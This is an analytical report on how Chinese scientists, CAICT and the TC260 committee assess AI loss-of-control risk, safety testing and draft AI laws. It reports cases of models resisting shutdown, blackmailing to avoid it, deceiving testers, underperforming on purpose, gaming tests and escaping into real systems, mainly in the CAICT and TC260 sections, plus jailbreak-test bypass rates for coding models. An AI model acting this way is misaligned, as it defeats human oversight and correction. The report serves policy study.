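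Liu and colleagues compare humans and AGI to an employer and an agent, except that this agent can work out its own strategy from what it knows. Good behaviour in early tests therefore gives no assurance about later behaviour. This is the article's strongest argument, and anyone who tests AI systems today has to address it.

Much of this comes from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Liu and colleagues cite it for the "treacherous turn", the point at which an AI that has behaved well while weak turns against people. They also use its four ways of choosing a machine's motives:

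- **Direct specification** means writing down rules or goals. Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human leaves "harm" and "human" undefined, and a machine told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
- **Domesticity** means giving the machine the goal of limiting its own ambitions.
- **Augmentation** means starting with an agent whose motives are already good and making it more intelligent. Its motives might not survive the change.
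- **Indirect normativity** means giving the machine a procedure for working out the right standards, instead of the standards themselves.

The article doesn't choose between them. Its more practical advice is to set explicit rules for each action and to monitor the system so that people can interrupt it, using "trusted computing", a security technique that checks whether a computer is behaving as expected. It also calls for common standards, international cooperation and more trained specialists. Thirteen of its 23 references are in Chinese, but the main works it cites on making advanced AI safe are in English. The article contains few new ideas about AI, so English-speaking readers who missed it mainly missed the fact that leading Chinese scientists had taken up these ideas and put them to an official academy before ChatGPT existed.

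Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese views of AI, calls the article "rather meandering", and the Chinese text supports that description. The article lists uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) as one of three dangers, but its proposed remedies include research that would let AGI "produce autonomous consciousness" as humans do. Logogram suggests that the term may have a different meaning in each passage. The Chinese term is the same in both, so the inconsistency isn't a translation error.

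Logogram's second complaint is that the article is incoherent about human values. The article first presents evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the best, as a feasible way to put values into a machine. It then says that copying the process by which people acquired their values would be extremely hard, and would work only in a complete simulation of a human brain. The passage looks like a hurried summary of the options in Bostrom's book, with the connecting arguments left out. If so, the problem is poor exposition more than confused thinking, though the passage still offers no plan for building a safe machine.

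### How the article reached English readers

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) has an English page on the journal's website with the title, abstract and references, but no English version of the full text. A Malaysian library catalogue carries the same abstract and lists the article, by Liu and colleagues, as Chinese. It still counts as an English-language article under ETO's definition.

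The English abstract mentions "significant security risks" and the need to prepare for an unknown era, but not the intelligence explosion or the catastrophe. Someone who read only the abstract would take the paper for a routine call for better standards.

English speakers who learned more about the article relied on people who had read it in Chinese. A Concordia AI analyst described it in a talk in February 2022, eight months after it came out. The analyst explained how it drew on Bostrom and pointed out that Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI. Logogram later quoted several passages in English and criticised them.

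Foreign readers are most likely to notice the line about certain disaster, which is misleading on its own. Liu and colleagues believe catastrophe is the default outcome, but they go on to say that people should design a *controlled* intelligence explosion by setting the right starting conditions and keeping the results within limits that humans can accept. They also want the world to pool its scientific talent to speed up AGI research.

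### Whether to build strong AI at all

The reference list also points to a debate among Chinese scientists about whether anyone should try to build strong AI. In 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua discussed this in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the country's association for computer scientists. According to Liu and colleagues, he said that recent progress had all been in weak AI and that mainstream researchers were not aiming for strong AI, and he advised against pursuing it because of the dangers. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity couldn't confine itself to weak AI, because nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence and the deepest questions about the brain remain unsolved.

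Huang's answer conflates the claim that someone will eventually build strong AI with the claim that a particular country or laboratory should hurry to build it. The second doesn't follow from the first, and a delay could leave time to solve the safety problems that his own article describes. His better argument is that a ban on building minds might also slow research on how minds work, but that has to be weighed against a risk he later called catastrophic.

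His earlier writing helps to explain his position. In a 2015 essay on whether humans could build a "superbrain", he saw no fundamental barrier to copying the human brain in a machine, according to Logogram. He hoped that such a machine would be less narrow-minded than people are, and that humanity would join a grander course of evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether "angels or devils" would come. People who expect machines to be better than us have less reason to fear that machines will take our place. The 2021 article is much gloomier, though he wrote it with six other people.

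Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months, but in 2025 he argued against slowing AI down, saying that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp and should build stronger shields instead. Logogram points out that BAAI hasn't produced much research on such defenses.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and a professor at Tsinghua, argues that a machine can't become truly intelligent while it obeys people completely, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, engineers can't build a machine that is both fully intelligent and fully under control, and people will have to decide how much of each they want. But people could set a machine's goals and leave it free to choose its methods, as employers do with good employees. Zhang also has a commercial interest in the subject, as chief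 scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

At a 2022 conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, he said that people had lost control of robots while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, although they had expected this to happen only when robots became about as clever as humans.

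## The safety reports of CAICT, a government think tank

CAICT publishes long reports on AI risk in Chinese. One from November 2025 ranks the risks by how urgently they need governing, with loss of control near the bottom. The ranking is a useful clue to how seriously people close to a Chinese ministry take that danger, though it isn't government policy. Most of what English speakers can learn about the report comes from a few lines in Concordia AI's newsletter.

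### How CAICT influences policy

CAICT advises its parent ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that it also manages an MIIT laboratory for evaluating AI. But much of its influence comes through companies. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also secretary-general of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include many of the firms that CAICT tests. Companies have a commercial reason to take part in these tests, since they can show customers a good score.

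Officials help write some of the reports. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* covers a set of slides whose four authors came from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. This shared authorship makes it hard to separate CAICT's advice from the ministries' own thinking.

CAICT puts its research into practice partly through voluntary commitments by companies. In December 2024 it drafted a set of AI safety commitments and released them through the alliance. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, and 18 of them had disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments, according to CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025)*. They gave 43 examples, on subjects such as safety teams, adversarial testing and emergency response. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for how companies manage AI risk. Both are ways for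 CAICT to influence companies, though neither shows that any particular report changed a binding rule.

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu led the release of a national version of the commitments, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity site, published the full text in Chinese and English. The English title translates *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety, as "security and safety". CAICT can evidently produce English when it wants foreigners to read something, but its long reports are mainly for Chinese companies and officials, who don't need a translation.

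### Two reports with almost the same name

CAICT released two easily confused reports within about six weeks of each other. The first, whose title ChinAI translates as "AI Safety/Security Research Report", came out on 24 November 2025 and contains the ranking. The second is dated January 2026 but has the year 2025 on its cover. It has the word "governance" in its title and contains no ranking.

The January report is mostly a manual for companies. It reviews regulation in China and abroad, then divides the dangers into those that arise inside the technology and those that arise from its use. Some of the evidence on the first kind comes from CAICT's own tests, in which every language model made things up in at least 10% of its outputs, and every model that also handles images or other media did so in at least 30%.

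CAICT's main proposal is a framework it calls "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the stages of developing, deploying and using an AI system. A company therefore needs both rules and technical measures at each stage. While developing a model, for example, it should decide which risks it will accept, clean the training data and have a team attack the model to find weaknesses. Before deployment, it should check the surrounding software for security flaws. Once people are using the system, the company should control access, label AI-generated content and watch for users who become emotionally dependent. A later chapter gives examples from finance, healthcare, transport, energy and telecoms.

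CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, among others, for help with the report. Involving companies is a sensible way to write a manual they will use, but CAICT also tests Alibaba's models for safety, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it judges.

### Why loss of control ranks low

The November report weighs each risk by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology involved. AI Safety in China summarises the result as follows.

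| Priority | Example | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | None given | Serious and likely, and already present in current systems |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology |
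| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Little or no threat so far, or a threat of limited scope |

CAICT thinks a loss of control over AGI is unlikely to happen soon, though it doesn't deny that this would be terrible. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

There's a decent argument for this. A regulator can write a rule about chatbot data today and check next month whether companies obey it, but nobody knows how to write an equally precise rule for a system that doesn't exist yet. Watching and preparing may therefore be all a ministry can usefully do.

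Still, the method seems biased against this kind of risk. If AGI is unlikely to escape control soon mainly because nobody has built it, then "low likelihood" and "immature technology" are largely the same reason, and CAICT counts it twice. The ranking also gives severity surprisingly little weight. If one accident is a hundred times less likely than another but would do ten thousand times as much damage, its expected harm is a hundred times greater, yet a scheme like CAICT's could easily rank it lower. And a low near-term likelihood is a poor reason to wait if preparing would take many years.

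The likelihoods themselves are uncertain. CAICT concedes in its January report that it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons. If so, the probability of losing control of a future AGI must be at least as hard to calculate, and a ranking that depends on it deserves little confidence.

The January report also describes current models behaving in ways that look like early versions of the problem. It cites experiments by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite explicit instructions to allow it. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time to avoid being shut down, and research suggesting that some models behave better when they detect a test. The scenarios were artificial and no one lost control of anything,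 but the results make it harder to treat the subject as a matter only for future technology.

CAICT's evidence on AI self-awareness is much weaker. The November report lists self-awareness as a frontier risk and cites a case of AI agents communicating in a non-human language. But programs don't need to be aware of anything to exchange signals that people don't understand.

The two reports do seem to agree about timing. The January report's final chapter begins with near- and medium-term priorities, such as tracing AI-generated content and making models' decisions easier to explain. Only after these does the chapter discuss the distant future, when AI may exceed human intelligence and perhaps become self-aware. The report considers it very uncertain whether AI's behaviour will then match humanity's core interests. That order fits a medium-low priority fairly well.

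### Testing models that write code

CAICT's most substantial evidence is about models that write code. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 openly available coding models, and the November report gave the full results. According to ChinAI, nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

The tests covered ordinary failures, such as faulty code, as well as misuse, such as writing malware. In each test, the model had to turn a written request into code, rewrite existing code or explain code in words. The January report describes the test set for coding models in CAICT's safety benchmark, which CAICT presumably used here. To build it, CAICT turned fragments of real open-source projects into risky examples and added known tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 types of programming job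 and 13 methods of attack.

The results, as reported by AI Safety in China, were not reassuring:

- In the written-request tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the output could do real harm without any changes.
- Against the more advanced tricks, models refused less than 40% of the time.
- Models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time.
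- Explaining code also produced errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower.

CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Most of the detailed results are anonymous, so even readers of Chinese can't easily tell which company did badly. But Alibaba made nine of the 15 models, and only four models were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's must have been medium or high risk.

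These figures mostly measure whether a model will help an attacker, not whether that help would be enough to break into a well-defended network. PACEbench, a 2025 test by Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions, examined the second question. The seven frontier models it tested managed some simple attacks but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. PACEbench concluded that models at the time weren't yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion may not hold for long, because abilities can improve quickly, while a downloadable model keeps its weak safeguards unless someone fixes them.

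CAICT also tested reasoning models. With the company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories of content. Another result was that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 3% is much less worrying than a rise from 20% to 60%.

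CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The new round extends well beyond chatbots and coding models. ChinAI highlights tests of AI smartphones, model development platforms, agents that automate security work, and how independently AI can write code. The test of independent coding could provide evidence about loss of control, depending on what CAICT measures, but the announcement gave few details. Any results CAICT has published since have attracted little notice in English.

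### What the two English accounts kept

AI Safety in China and ChinAI both covered the November report but drew quite different points from it. One gives its length as 58 pages and the other as 40, but the month and the ratings of the 15 models match, so it's almost certainly the same document.

AI Safety in China gives the ranking, the reasons for it and the percentages from the coding tests. It also relays CAICT's view that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. It points out that CAICT's report doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, although Yu had publicly stressed their importance.

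The full item describes the ranking fairly, but the summary at the top leaves out the very high severity of loss of control and the advice to prepare for it. It gives only the medium-to-low priority and the reason, which is that loss of control is unlikely soon. Concordia AI has also worked with CAICT to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. That may give it better access and perhaps a reason to be polite, though its remark about the missing risks suggests it is still willing to criticize CAICT.

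ChinAI's post on the report leaves out the ranking. It covers the breakdown by company, results for the two high-risk models, the finding about R1's reasoning, and a flaw found at Peking University that could make R1 reason endlessly. Ding says he had got through only half of the PDF, although the post links to what it labels a full translation. Someone who read only the post would conclude, roughly correctly, that CAICT's priorities are cyberattacks, tricked chatbots and sensitive content. They wouldn't learn that CAICT had also considered loss of control, called it extremely severe and decided it could wait.

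The report reached ChinAI partly by luck. Readers had voted for the announcement of the 2026 tests, but it had too little content to fill an issue, so Ding translated the November report instead. The January slides had also won a vote, "overwhelmingly", although Ding was hoping for an article called "The People who Resist AI". So ChinAI's readers want CAICT's reports, but there are too few people to translate them, and Ding asked for help with the full text behind the slides.

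### Finding the original

AI Safety in China doesn't give the CAICT report's title in its text, which makes it harder to check the ranking against the original. A search for a 2025 CAICT report on AI safety could easily turn up the January one, and a reader who didn't find the ranking there might wrongly conclude that Concordia AI had made a mistake.

English titles are little help because they vary with the translator. ChinAI translates the subject of the January report as "safety/security governance", while taibo.cn's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026) has "security governance". The taibo.cn notice is in English but reads like machine translation, with phrases such as "endogenous safety exposure". The Chinese cover also has two titles, one calling the report a blue book and the other a research report. CAICT's *AI Risk Governance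 Report* (2024) is in the English section of CAICT's website, but its text is in Chinese.

Some results appear on WeChat first. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a WeChat post as its source for the first round of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024. WeChat is built for people who already follow an account, and Western search engines cover its posts poorly, though there don't seem to be good measurements of how poorly. Posts can also disappear, which is presumably why the survey's citation includes an archived copy.

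CAICT's website was open to at least some foreign visitors in 2024, because *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites reports on the site and has copies of them in Perma.cc, an American web archive. The Dutch study found that many Chinese government sites don't load properly from abroad, but blocking probably isn't the main reason so few of CAICT's reports reach English-speaking readers.

Even people who read Chinese and follow CAICT closely can miss some of its work. In the summer of 2025 Ding reviewed its safety benchmark and concluded that the scope was shrinking, because an update that May had covered only hallucinations. He repeated the point when he wrote about the January slides. Some issues later he corrected himself, because CAICT had tested the 15 coding models in the meantime and he had missed it.

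## The TC260 safety framework and standards

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives loss of control more prominence than CAICT's ranking does. The September 2026 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework describes models that refused to shut down and models that broke into real computer systems. That edition came out in Chinese and English at the same time, so a lack of translation can't explain why a reader abroad hasn't seen it. TC260's detailed standards on generative AI deal mostly with what a chatbot may say. They are much harder to follow from abroad because English translations have often come late and some final texts have been unavailable to the public for months, even in Chinese.

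### How TC260 works

TC260 is part of the Standardization Administration of China. It takes guidance on the AI framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its job is to get institutes, companies and officials to agree on texts as broad as the framework or as narrow as a guide to installing and removing a particular AI agent. It can't pass laws. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes a chain in which the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape rules for each industry, and companies grade their own risks by those rules.

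Xinhua's official announcement of the third edition, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology as two of the main drafters. The CAC, as regulator, also guided the work. Research institutes and companies took part too, and OhmyNews puts the total at 26 organisations.

Until 2026, TC260's work on AI safety was done mainly by a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies. In March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group solely for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to AI Safety in China, his four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates IT security. Because its leaders include people from police and cybersecurity bodies, the group is unlikely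 to treat runaway AI separately from hacking and illegal content.

At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. The six priorities TC260 published a few days later were more practical. They include grading AI applications by risk, protecting personal data, and ensuring the safety of agents and of chatbots that act like people.

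The group also inherited a backlog. In January 2025 TC260 had published a list of the standards it would need to put the 2024 framework into practice. By spring 2026 it hadn't updated the list to fit the 2025 edition, and a third edition followed in September 2026. TC260 seems to be revising the framework faster than the standards meant to implement it.

### Loss of control in the three editions

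TC260 released the first edition of its framework on 9 September 2024. In it, TC260 warned that it could not rule out AI one day obtaining resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to Reuters' paraphrase in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

In the second edition, dated 15 September 2025, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then start acquiring resources and seeking power. It also added a principle on "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

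TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third edition, dated 14 September 2026, puts part of the warning in the present tense. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this trend will outrun human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance" (a literal translation). This is milder than the language of Gao Wen and his co-authors, who called it an intelligence explosion in 2021, but they were writing in an academic journal and the framework was drafted under a regulator.

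The list of risks is blunter. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do and refuse instructions. A box in the text gives examples:

- Some models, told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
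- Some exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

OhmyNews counts the cases of deception and refused shutdown among the additions in this edition. TC260 lists them alongside hallucination as faults of existing models. That doesn't strictly conflict with CAICT's low ranking for loss of control, which was about AGI.

The box shows that people working for a Chinese regulator believed reports of such behavior and thought them important enough to print. The framework is not independent evidence that models behave this way. TC260 attributes the first two kinds of case only to "industry reports" and names no model or company. The shutdown case closely resembles the Palisade Research experiments that CAICT cited in January, and the last case resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems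 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

TC260's remedies are less developed than its warnings, at least for extreme cases. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control, and for research into shared international rules on catastrophic risks. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", so it is unlikely to propose a pause. Its advice on agents is more concrete. In an appendix, according to OhmyNews, TC260 recommends that companies give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for risky operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentary compares this to the work of a personnel department.

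The drafters themselves describe testing as a weak point. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model guardrails. A colleague from the Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

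### The official English text

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, distributes a copy of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). According to a disclaimer in that copy, TC260 supplied the English text itself. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the second edition in English as a more detailed version of the first with a new scheme for grading risks. The third edition is a single bilingual file, with 48 pages of Chinese followed by 82 of English.

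Judging by the headings, the English of the third edition follows the Chinese section by section. It translates the principle on loss of control exactly, and TC260 neither hides the subject from foreign readers nor plays it up for them. The translation is a bit careless, though. One heading misspells "management" as "managment". More confusingly, the Chinese word for risks that spread from AI into society (衍生) is translated as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on remedies. TC260 puts AI's escape from human control in this category, so a reader who searches the English text for only one of these words will miss the relevant material in the other chapter. Every heading translates *anquan* as "safety", even above passages on stolen model weights and backdoors. Headings are easy to translate, so comparing the politically awkward passages line by line would be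 a stricter test of faithfulness.

Foreign newspapers covered the framework, but slowly. The Reuters story in The Straits Times, published about two hours before Xinhua carried the announcement of the third edition, covers only the first two. Three weeks later, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an English-language column in The Korea Times, highlighted the line about self-acceleration.

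### What the generative AI standards require

The framework makes recommendations, and the standards detail what a company should do. CSET (2025) lists four TC260 documents on generative AI in an overview of its translations.

| Document | Published in Chinese | CSET's translation | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document on basic requirements | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | Basis for the national standards below |
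| Draft standard on basic requirements | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Finished April 2025, public two months later |
| Draft standard on labelling data | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | Finished April 2025, no public full text found by 19 December 2025 |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | Finished April 2025, no public full text found by 19 December 2025 |

The technical document lists more than 30 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as biased algorithms, leaked personal information and copyright infringement. Others are particular to China, and the document includes guidance on how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history. After the October 2023 draft, TC260 added a clause that requires a check on the supply chain for the model's hardware and software.

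The draft standard on basic requirements covers some ordinary cybersecurity, but CSET finds that its main purpose is to stop models from producing content the Communist Party objects to. This includes pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The other two drafts address the same concern at an earlier stage, with rules for training data and the workers who label it.

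Companies have to check the results. China Media Project reports that the standard requires them to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language the service supports, and to update it at least once a month. The questions have to cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first.

A set of sample questions shows more clearly what this means in practice. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the questions, and their sellers marketed them as a supplement. They check whether a model's answers reflect the view that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that Taiwan's democratisation "undermines national unity", and that a public artwork can count as terrorism or extremism. The questions aren't part of the standard, so a company could in principle set different limits, but this would be risky because it has to file its model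 with the CAC before it can legally launch it in China.

Some of the delays in the table come from slow translation, and others from TC260 not publishing the full text of its standards. CSET translated the technical document in five weeks but took about nineteen months to translate each of the two drafts on data. By then TC260 had finished the final versions, so English readers got careful translations of superseded drafts. More translators would fix this delay, but nobody can translate a standard whose text isn't public. CSET says that TC260 now often holds back the full text of new standards for months, and calls this a step backward in transparency. When the standards took effect on 1 November 2025, CSET still hadn't found a full public text of two of them. Companies that helped draft them presumably knew what they contained, but smaller Chinese developers may have had no more access than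 English-speaking readers.

### The report on AI agents

TC260 turned to AI agents after OpenClaw, an agent program, spread rapidly in China in early 2026 and alarmed the cybersecurity authorities. The committee first drafted a practical guide to using OpenClaw safely, then published a 90-page report on the safety and security of agents in general.

The report, as AI Safety in China summarises it, divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. It identifies 11 threats across them and proposes measures against each. Most of the threats are practical problems a company could face this year, such as leaked data, tools used without permission, and one failure setting off others. A few of the measures, such as limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, also suggest some concern about loss of control.

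TC260 proposes eight new standards in the report and wants six of them within a year or two. They would cover how to test agents, how agents connect and work with each other, and how to classify their uses by risk. A basic framework for agent security is listed first and will probably come out first.

The newsletter's account of the report is about 200 words long, and there doesn't seem to be a fuller one in English. It gives a rough idea of what the report covers, but a developer who wanted to compare the report's 11 threats with an American list would need the Chinese text. English readers do now have an official text on the same subject, the 14-page appendix on agents in the English half of the TC260 framework.

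Some of this is turning into firmer rules. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's bad behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

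### Whether safety means the same thing

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading AI developers in the United States and China. His main evidence, as China Media Project quotes him, is the safety commitments that CAICT drafted in December 2024 and 17 Chinese companies signed.

China Media Project's Alex Colville objects that the Party decides what a pledge means. Ten of those 17 companies also contributed to the generative AI standards, so they knew that "safety" in China includes keeping a chatbot's answers in line with the Party. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchanges. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's recommended some but also praised the government's work.

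Colville is right about the standards. A rule that requires developers to train models to treat Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity makes some people less safe, and no American laboratory means anything like that by "safety". But the censorship rules don't refute Singer's claim, which was about developers and their safeguards against catastrophe. A company can censor its chatbot because the law requires it and also worry that its AI agents will escape.

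The framework supports Singer on the substance of the worry. It lists deception, refused shutdowns and escapes from test environments, risks that could also appear in an American laboratory's safety report. TC260 criticises both the closed models that leading American companies sell and the open models that Chinese companies promote, so the framework isn't simply an advertisement for Chinese products. The committee objects to closed models because outsiders can't audit their safeguards, and to open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy.

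It is less certain whether Chinese developers share the worry, and the two views reported in the Korea Times show little consensus on safeguards. A DeepSeek paper co-authored by the company's founder warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that developers "may need to speed up" to feel them.

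The Chinese government's list of AI risks is longer than any American one. Under supply chains, TC260 counts foreign export controls as a risk "inherent" in AI, although they are trade restrictions rather than a property of the technology. OhmyNews reports that the third edition also includes ideological security and "cognitive warfare".

Party theorists go much further. In his newsletter AI Under Heaven, Colville describes a September 2026 article by two senior researchers at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials in ideology. They discuss opaque algorithms and autonomous weapons that make fatal mistakes, but much of the article is about the United States, which they fear might use AI to stir up "colour revolutions", meaning popular uprisings against governments. They also fear that training data will spread "historical nihilism", the Party's term for versions of history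 it rejects, and that the sheer volume of English text online amounts to "cultural colonisation".

The journal is for academics, and Colville concedes that it's unclear how many officials agree. But the minister of state security has similar priorities. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports on an article he published the day before the framework came out. He names six risks from AI, beginning with hostile forces that use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten the political system. The other five, which don't include loss of control, are cyberattacks, leaked secrets, foreign monopolies, the strain on social governance and changes in warfare.

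Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to The Standard. That may well be true of the scientists he works with, but official Chinese documents differ in more than framing and priority, because they treat historical nihilism as a risk and most Americans wouldn't.

The different meanings matter most when the rules become specific. A Chinese company knows how many questions it must ask to test whether its chatbot is politically reliable. But the 2024 technical document, as Ng noted, sets no concrete tests for dangerous abilities. The mandatory standard on agents could change that if its drafters turn the cases in the framework's box into tests that models must pass.

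## Draft AI laws written by Chinese legal scholars

Since August 2023, three groups of Chinese legal scholars have each published a complete draft AI law, while the legislature has yet to publish an official one. Two of the three drafts are available in full in English. One translation came out about two weeks after the Chinese text, much faster than CSET's translations of TC260's draft standards on data. But the journal articles in which these scholars defend their clauses seem to have stayed mostly in Chinese, perhaps because translators choose documents that look like future law.

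### What an expert draft is

When the Chinese government announces plans for a law, scholars sometimes write their own drafts, and parts of these may end up in the official one, as Webster and Zhou explain in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. These expert drafts look like statutes, with numbered articles, penalties and a blank for the effective date, but they have no legal force. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced it was preparing an AI law. That August a team led by Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), released the first version of its Model AI Law.

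These scholars have no commission to legislate, but they do have ties to the government. Zhou's team had government research funding and was in constant contact with regulators, according to the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law*. The drafters said they wanted to guide legislators and to draw on the ideas of scholars around the world. The newspaper Legal Daily reported that they launched version 3.0 at a forum run by a branch of the China Law Society. The group around Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, has seven members, one of whom works at CAICT.

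Scholars with good government connections can still have little influence on the final law. In 2005 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) finished a draft law on personal information that a government office had requested. The government's work on the law then stalled for years, and the law that took effect in 2021 contains little of that draft.

The same may happen to the AI drafts. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing a text, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. So far it has only added a general article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. In April 2026 state media ran two articles opposing a single AI law, one of them on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe", according to AI Safety in China. Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs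 such a law now.

### Who may build powerful AI

The biggest difference between the drafts is whether a company needs permission before it develops a risky system. In Zhou's version 1.0, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the state keeps a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Anyone who wants to develop or offer something on the list first needs a permit (Articles 23 and 24). Applicants must be legal entities in China, have a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that they have safety controls and emergency plans (Article 25). The regulator normally decides within 45 days of accepting an application (Article 27). Companies whose products aren't on the list only have to register them.

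The draft doesn't include the list, which a new National AI Office would write later, so it's hard to judge how strict the law would be. Mingli Shi, a commentator in the DigiChina forum, worried that a long or vague list could hold the technology back, but a short one could leave out the most capable models.

Developers of "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, have extra duties under Article 43 whether or not their models are on the list. Each must publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development.

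*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), usually known as the Scholars' Draft, has no general permit requirement but sets special rules for "critical AI". This includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use (Article 50). The draft doesn't specify that level. Providers of critical AI must register it, and both developers and providers must assess its risks at least once a year and prepare for emergencies (Articles 53 to 56).

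Article 77 requires developers of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "general AI" or "AGI", to make it safe with "value alignment" and other techniques, test it regularly and report the results to the government. Article 94 defines the term only as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in multiple fields. Today's chatbots arguably meet that definition, so the duty could apply to existing products. The translator explains in a note that "general AI" is the better translation for this reason, but the English text of Article 77 uses "AGI". Someone who read only that article would probably think the scholars were regulating a future superintelligence.

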